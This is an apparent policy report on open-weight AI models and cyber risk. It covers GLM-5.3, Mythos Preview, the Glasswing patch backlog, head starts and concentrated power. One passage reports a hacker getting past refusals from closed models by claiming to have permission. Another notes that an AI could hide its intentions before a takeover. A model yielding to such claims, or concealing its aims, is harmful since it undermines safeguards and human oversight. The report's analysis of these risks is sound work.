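Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is the most promising protection for open weights, because it leaves little for an attacker to uncover. But it doesn't work if the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models could still use dangerous text in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find such text itself. A well-funded group could also collect its own data and continue the training. Models near the frontier are many times larger than the ones in the study and may be able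 to work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A general assistant doesn't need detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous, but a coding model must be able to recognise memory errors, which attackers can also exploit. Filtering out such knowledge would remove much of what makes coding models useful.

Developers can still choose not to add offensive skills deliberately. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. Without that practice, the model would probably have been less dangerous, but also less useful to the defenders it was meant for.

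### What happened in October 2026

Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the field began calling the month "Black October". The incidents included the flaws in PHP, a maximum-severity flaw in the software platform GitLab, and a set of compromised keys that could have let attackers impersonate legitimate websites. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights less than two months earlier, so it was natural to suspect a connection.

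The PHP flaws received the most attention, but the security firm Calif found them and built exploits in early August, before the weights were available. It relied on human experts and on frontier models accessed through an OpenAI programme for defenders, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and Wiz, Google's security company, later found the flaws independently. Wiz used in-house models, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug.

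Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* gives another reason to doubt that open weights were responsible. An exploit for these flaws has to be adapted to each target, and Hacktron found that frontier models could do this in hours, while the open models it tested couldn't do it at all. As a security vendor, Hacktron benefits from concern about such attacks, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what open models can do.

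Other incidents that week don't fit the suspicion either. Plex had released fixes in early August for the four Media Server flaws that attackers were using in October, and the compromised keys were already weak. Public accounts don't break down the month's vulnerabilities by the tools used to find them, so open models may have contributed to the total. But nobody has shown that they caused the surge, and the best-documented discoveries came from defenders using closed models.

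It is harder to know what the attackers used. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the first 45 minutes, and millions later. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. On 26 October the firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in four places, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. It found signs that the attackers had used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. If the attackers used an open-weight model, its developer would have no record of it.

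Some of the trouble came from how people disclosed the flaws. Technical details leaked before a fix was ready, and OpenAI publicised its discovery the same day. Volunteers did much of the work on the fixes while attackers were already trying to break in. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. Models that help defenders can therefore cause harm when they find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, even if only trusted people have access.

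### The predicted disaster

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that the fallout "could be severe" if attackers got hold of such a model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had proved such warnings wrong, because it had comparable abilities and anyone could download it, yet not much had changed. He thought that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no abrupt change.

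In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published in October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. He expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry learns to handle software differently, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. With a browser flaw, for example, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

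The most dire predictions about GLM-5.3 have not come true so far. Two months after its release, public infrastructure hadn't collapsed, and the worst confirmed damage was closer to a bad month for security teams than to a national emergency. But two months is a short time for criminals to adapt their work to a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

The quiet start is also poor evidence for Lambert's claim about April. Defenders had been using Mythos for more than four months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and they found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

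## How long a restriction lasts and what the time is worth

In April 2026, selected defenders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to it on some tests. The months in between were a head start, the time from when a capability first appears in a restricted model to when it appears in a freely available one. Delay does some good by itself because it postpones the harm from attacks, but if defenders do nothing with the time, they will face the same attacks later.

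### Toner's adaptation buffer

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang want to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists indefinitely. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that the danger is real but thinks keeping these models from terrorists is the wrong goal, especially over more than a couple of years.

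The most capable models need enormous computing clusters, which governments can plausibly track. But a government that worries about one particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, has to stop it from spreading even after it needs far less computing power. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years before a gaming chip can do what once required a world-class cluster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's measurements, puts the delay at a year or less.

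Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls are somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that even these controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

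Toner would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available. The buffer can start before any model has the capability, so it may be longer than the head start. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases or forecasting better. During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended this kind of adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

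How much a longer head start helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can find N serious flaws, and defenders fix a share r of the remaining ones each month. After T months, the number left is

N(1 − r)^T

If there are 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, 656 are left after four months and 478 after seven. At 2% a month, 922 are left after four months and 868 after seven. Defenders therefore fix many more flaws in four months at the faster rate than in seven months at the slower one.

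Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that might escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

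AISI used two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, and models get five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest usually require more than ten years of that experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

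The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier.

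The open models were also much cheaper. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. Still, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the best model.

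AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the results couldn't show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

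GLM-5.3 soon provided a test of that. In October, Barry and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas CAISI had estimated about four. In an earlier study described by The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured how long a human would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
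| AISI | Cyber skills, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

### Why the estimates differ

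A developer's head start can more or less end in one skill while remaining large in another. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, its GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the lag, which is almost twice as long on private tests. However, private testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the lag.

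A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. On Lyptus's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models that lag by 5.7 months can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can.

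The measured lag also depends on the date, because it is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out and then grows until the next one. It isn't clear that open models are catching up overall. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber ability fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

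Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models, and the model was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing and didn't sell the model to the public, so that those organisations could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Help Net Security lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

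By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

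Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open rival to Mythos, on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later wrote that the models their company had been preparing for "have now arrived".

Mythos Preview's cyber skills may have been less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models. Glasswing is also good publicity for Anthropic, which sells security products, so the number of bugs fixed is better evidence of the project's value than the number found.

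### What defenders had fixed by August

Some partners fixed many flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. But Anthropic didn't say in its May update how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

More information is available about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The company's public dashboard counts flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and patches, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines a late-August update. The latest count is from Anthropic (2026).

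| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Two days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had therefore patched fewer than 2% of the possible flaws. Even the count of 421 fixed flaws may be too high, since Garrity found only 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his count against the ledger. Anthropic thinks the ledger misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them.

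Maintainers patched about three flaws a day before and after the August update. At that rate, fixing the flaws they knew about in November would take roughly four years.

The bottleneck is the number of people available to check and fix flaws. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, so the maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to weed out any false alarms themselves. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Businesses fixing their own code did much better. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public.

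There was also little time to fix flaws. The software industry customarily keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days while the maintainers work on a fix. Flaws that Mythos found after 30 May were still within that period when GLM-5.3 came out.

The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic also prioritizes the worst flaws, so these probably make up a larger share of the 421 fixes than of the backlog. But other people had found and fixed at least 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so attackers could presumably find some of the rest.

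In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, which lets outsiders check later that the description hasn't changed but doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

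The head start seems to have helped companies with their own engineers much more than it helped volunteers and everyone who depends on their code. Even the flaws that maintainers patched may still be present on many computers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "patched upstream" only means that a fix is in the project's own code.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix days or weeks before users get the update. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. This used to require an expert and a lot of time.

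*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. These attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

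An attack costs $1,000 only once somebody has a working set-up. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without producing a successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

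This makes early fixes more valuable. When Mozilla published a fix in May, few attackers had a model that could turn it into an exploit before users received the update. Since August, every published fix may have started a race between attackers writing an exploit and users receiving the update. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to write an exploit. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. A project that learned to do this during a head start would still benefit after the head start ended, whereas a list of unfixed flaws would be of little use.

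### The case that restriction is pointless

Two months before GLM-5.3 came out, Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren described a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got around these by claiming to have permission. Uren thinks the same hacker could now use an open model on his own computer. He wants governments to improve security everywhere and prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

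Uren is probably right about ordinary hacking, which no longer requires a frontier model. But the hacker used closed models that were on sale to the public, so his success is evidence of weak safeguards, not evidence against restricting access to a much better model. Rapid spread does show that a restriction can't last, but a temporary one can still be useful because the security improvements Uren recommends take time.

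The value of five months depends on how quickly defenders can update their software. A browser maker that ships every week can send out about 20 updates in that time. A hospital that has to test each patch on old equipment might manage one or two, and it may not have had access to the restricted model.

Biological defences often take even longer to build. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models on biology as well as cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites the non-profit SaferAI. In a few months, a government could buy masks or tighten screening of DNA orders, but it couldn't develop a universal flu vaccine. It would have to start work on the vaccine when the capability was forecast but did not yet exist.

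### What could lengthen or end the lag

Tighter controls on chips might keep Chinese developers further behind. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, which follows the main training run and usually takes far fewer chips. Controls could delay the next large base model without preventing a sudden improvement in an existing one, and they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

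Limits on distillation could help if open developers depend on copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports an allegation that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. A restricted model is harder to copy this way because its developer can watch 200 vetted organisations more closely than millions of accounts. But Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview within five months, even though the public never had access to that model, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on its own cyber tasks. Stopping distillation would probably slow such developers, but distillation is unlikely to be the only thing keeping them close.

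If a leading laboratory published its best model's weights, the head start would end that day for everything the model could do. A rival's restrictions on a similar model would then protect very little. The lag could also grow if Z.ai and the other leading open developers kept their next models private, even with no change in what developers are able to build. Defenders would then gain time until someone else published an equivalent.

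## Concentrated power and the case for broad access

Giving defenders early access to a model also gives the company that owns it a head start. From April 2026, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and the others had to wait. Even people who think Anthropic chose well may not want one company to decide who can use every powerful model.

Advocates of openness argue that advanced AI gives economic and political power to whoever controls it. If developers restrict the best models, that power stays with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. The public can't rely on these companies and governments to answer for how they use it. Publishing the weights would spread the power among many more people, so advocates think developers should publish unless the danger is very great.

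Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

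### Who holds the power now

Both sides agree that AI confers power. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Anyone who believes AI could make this possible should also worry about a company or an elected government having sole access to it.

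Commercial power is easier to measure. Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4% of the money. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer.

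AI revenue is concentrated even where developers use open models heavily. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But revenue understates how much open models benefit their users, because a business that uses a free model keeps the money it would have paid for a closed one.

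### Who can overrule them

Shareholders will have little control over Anthropic. Citing the company's prospectus, the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many shares the company sells to the public. A separate trust elects most of the board, but the founders and employees can together overrule it. This could protect expensive safety work from impatient investors, but it also makes the public depend heavily on the founders' judgment.

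Governments can limit what companies do, but they may also misuse AI themselves. In February 2026, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, according to PPC Land.

Both sides can use this example. Anthropic could refuse only because the Pentagon couldn't download Claude and remove the safeguards itself. But Americans who feared mass surveillance were relying on one executive's refusal, and another executive might have agreed. The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about government and values open models partly because they make it harder for officials to interfere with access to information.

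### Does publishing weights disperse power?

Someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A university might run a few copies of a model that size, while a cloud company could run many thousands. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025.

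In 2017, Bostrom predicted that if everyone had the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data would matter more. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. Some people might prefer this to one laboratory dominating because of a lucky breakthrough, but it would hardly give ordinary people an equal share.

Bostrom also described how openness could help small groups. If developers keep everything secret, each has to make every discovery itself, which gives large teams a more than proportional advantage. If they share their ideas, a group's chance of adding the final insight is roughly proportional to its size. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers competes with 100 groups of 10. The company wins 99% of the time if the chance of winning rises with the square of a group's size, but only half the time if it is proportional to size. However,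 a winning group of 10 could gain enormous power with very little oversight.

The blogger Scott Alexander opposed OpenAI's early plans for openness because he expected algorithms that would let anyone match a frontier laboratory. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he explains that people can use today's open models but can't improve on them without a laboratory's resources. That overstates the limit, since fine-tuning costs little and can add useful skills, but nearly everyone who downloads the current frontier model lacks the resources to train the next one. This makes open weights less dangerous than he once feared, and also less effective at dispersing power.

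Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people mean by "democratising" AI:

- **Development:** Open weights help most here, because outsiders can study and adapt the model, but few can afford to build a frontier model of their own.
- **Use:** People can adapt an open model to their own needs, though most also need a simple interface. Some benefits don't require everyone to have access, since a few supervised scientists could use a risky drug-discovery model and make the resulting medicines available to all.
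- **Profits:** Users don't have to pay the developer, but the developer can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.
- **Governance:** Open weights help least with decisions about what companies may build and release. Publishing a model is itself a decision that a company usually makes alone.

Broad access spreads the ability to use and adapt AI much more than it spreads control over the most advanced systems. That power may still do harm once it is spread. In 2015, Musk hoped that if everybody had AI, nobody could use it to dominate everyone else. Bostrom replied that many AI systems built from the same code might share the same flaw, and that having many systems wouldn't guarantee that any of them acted in people's interests. If attack turned out to be much easier than defence, having more independent owners would also make it more likely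 that one of them used the technology destructively.

Openness can also make safety measures harder to adopt. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for something better, but one with close rivals might not be able to.

He considered starting open and closing later, when the danger was greater. This would preserve the early benefits of openness, but a developer that can change its mind hasn't credibly promised to share advanced AI. OpenAI's history shows how quickly such a policy can change.

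### What outside researchers can learn

Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers that the developer missed or preferred not to find, which is useful whether or not openness disperses power. Bostrom thought developers could more easily deceive themselves about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about what a system can do.

How much access researchers need depends on their work. For many tests, they only need to send questions and read the answers, which hosted access allows. Seger and colleagues note that research on making a model follow people's values usually requires fine-tuning, while interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs nearly full access. Hosted access can also leave researchers without basic facts about a model. Researchers who wanted to measure the effect of one kind of training on OpenAI's models had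 to leave out a comparison because they couldn't tell whether the models differed in any other way.

Supporters of openness often compare openly released AI models with open-source software such as Linux, whose users find and fix flaws together. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Most people want a software update that closes a security hole, but a safety update to an AI model may remove something its users like. Users can keep running the old version, and criminals will certainly do so.

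### Price, privacy and continuity of service

The investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text with AI at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Open models probably contributed, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But better chips, more efficient methods and fierce competition among the closed companies also lower prices. Nobody has shown how much prices would have fallen without open weights.

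Businesses that run a model on their own machines keep their data private and decide when to replace the model. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, customers had to move their applications to another model or see them break, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

A government can interrupt a hosted service even when the developer wants to continue it, as happened when an American order led Anthropic to suspend Fable. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects to countries depending on one supplier that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Open weights protect against this because a foreign government can't delete a model file that has already been downloaded, though a company's own government could still forbid it to use a Chinese model.

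### Access for poorer countries

Poorer countries could gain from lower prices and the freedom to adapt a model to languages that American companies neglect. Seger and colleagues mention EleutherAI and BigScience, open research groups with members on at least four continents and projects for speakers of less dominant languages. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) also argues that openness can give people more control over AI.

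The largest open models need far more computing power than a typical school or clinic owns, so smaller models that run on a laptop are more useful to them. The safety case for restricting frontier models does not justify withholding these smaller models.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 organisations replied with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories, and Hindustan Times later counted nearly 150.

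The signatories argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They expected more competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and said customers could avoid depending on a single supplier. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying separately.

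They admitted that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought closed models also had dangers, since these can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The Hugging Face break-in, disclosed that week, supports this point.

The letter also called for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but it is much harder to defend for model weights, which can't be recalled once released. The letter never explains when a restriction would stop being premature.

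Many of the letter's signatories would profit from this policy. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can offer open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give away models that undercut its rivals. OpenAI backed the letter shortly after the others, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), although it had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of improperly distilling its models. Mozilla is a less obvious case, but it has also long championed open software.

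### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He agreed that open weights expand access, increase competition in some areas and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

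He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about his main fears, because a hostile army could use a secret model and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He proposed that governments keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that a model acts against people's intentions. They would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

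Whether this test allows open frontier models depends on whether failing it blocks a model's release. If regulators test a model with its refusals removed, as attackers would use it, a dangerous open model should fail even if a hosted version with filters could pass. Blocking models that fail would then prohibit the open version but permit the hosted one. Amodei points to research on new training methods that might make open models safer, so the prohibition needn't be permanent. But until a developer has a method that works, the test would effectively ban it from releasing such a model openly.

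Krikorian disputes the idea that closed models are safer because their developers can cut people off. He argues that cutting people off affects only a laboratory's own customers, and that the dangerous people were never customers. But some were, including the hacker in Addis Ababa, who used Claude and GPT-5.2, and people Anthropic has banned whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons. Krikorian is right, though, that banning a customer achieves much less when an equally good open model is available.

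### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that closed companies use safety arguments to get rid of competition. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted by CSET, accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to persuade governments to require licences. More than 200 startups warned in July 2026 that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

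There is some evidence of lobbying. PPC Land describes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed that the administration ban open models. One anonymous account doesn't show that Anthropic was among them, and Amodei denies wanting a ban.

Anthropic has a strong interest in the outcome. According to its prospectus, "substantially all" of its revenue comes from its AI tools, and the differences between advanced models may narrow. Of Amodei's three measures, action against distillation would help Anthropic most directly, by making its models harder to copy. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. Mandatory testing would also apply to Anthropic, but large companies can absorb the cost much more easily than startups can. If a set of tests cost $5 million, Anthropic could pay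 for it with about 40 minutes of its third-quarter 2026 revenue, while a startup earning $20 million a year would have to spend a quarter of its annual revenue.

A rule can protect incumbents and still be justified. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors that don't adopt them. A company that spends money on safety has both a selfish and an honest reason to want its rivals to do the same. Governments can reduce the advantage to incumbents by exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, and by paying for tests themselves. They should be more suspicious if a company asks for rules that wouldn't affect its own models.

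### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander is neutral about open weights. He thinks they could make the difference between people being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", because a company that hosts a model only lets people use it temporarily and on the company's terms. He also expects criminals to misuse open models badly enough that governments eventually ban them, but he wouldn't campaign for a ban now.

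His reason is mostly political. People resent preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first one, so he would save political effort for dangers that give no warning. An AI takeover might be one, since a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't count hacking among them, because governments would act long before it destroyed the internet. He expects early action on biological attacks too, since AI should make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would be enough to cause a panic.

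Alexander admits that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack before a large one. Banning the model after the first attack, as he proposes, also wouldn't remove it from anybody's computer, which makes waiting a bad gamble if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

### Researcher access, public computing and delayed release

Developers could give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues suggest interfaces that allow more fine-tuning, or gated downloads in which each copy carries a unique fingerprint so that the developer can trace a leak. This would preserve much of the safety research that open weights make possible. But developers may choose friendly researchers, or refuse the kind of access that would expose a problem, so an independent body could decide who gets access instead.

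Offering the public prizes for reporting safety problems is a weaker substitute. An early OpenAI trial offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 1,500 reports, but few described anything OpenAI's own testers had not already noticed.

Publicly funded computing would help people who have a model but can't afford to run it, and it could support research that no company wants to pay for. Training a rival to the frontier models costs much more. In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a new general-purpose model at $10–100 million and cited projections of $1–10 billion in the coming years. A small public cluster would therefore let universities do more, but it wouldn't give them much power over the industry.

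Developers could also publish models once they are safely behind the frontier. Their users would still get privacy, low prices and protection from withdrawal.

| Benefit | Researcher access | Public computing | Open release behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety research | Mostly preserved if developers can't pick the researchers | Helps if researchers can also get the model | Preserved for older models only |
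| Competition and low prices | Hardly | Partly, if businesses can use it | Mostly |
| Privacy and continuity | No | Limited, since users depend on the operator | Yes, for those who can run the model |
| Access for poorer countries | Only by invitation | Only if they can use or build it | Yes, where hardware allows |
| Less concentrated power at the frontier | Hardly | Only at enormous scale | Slightly |

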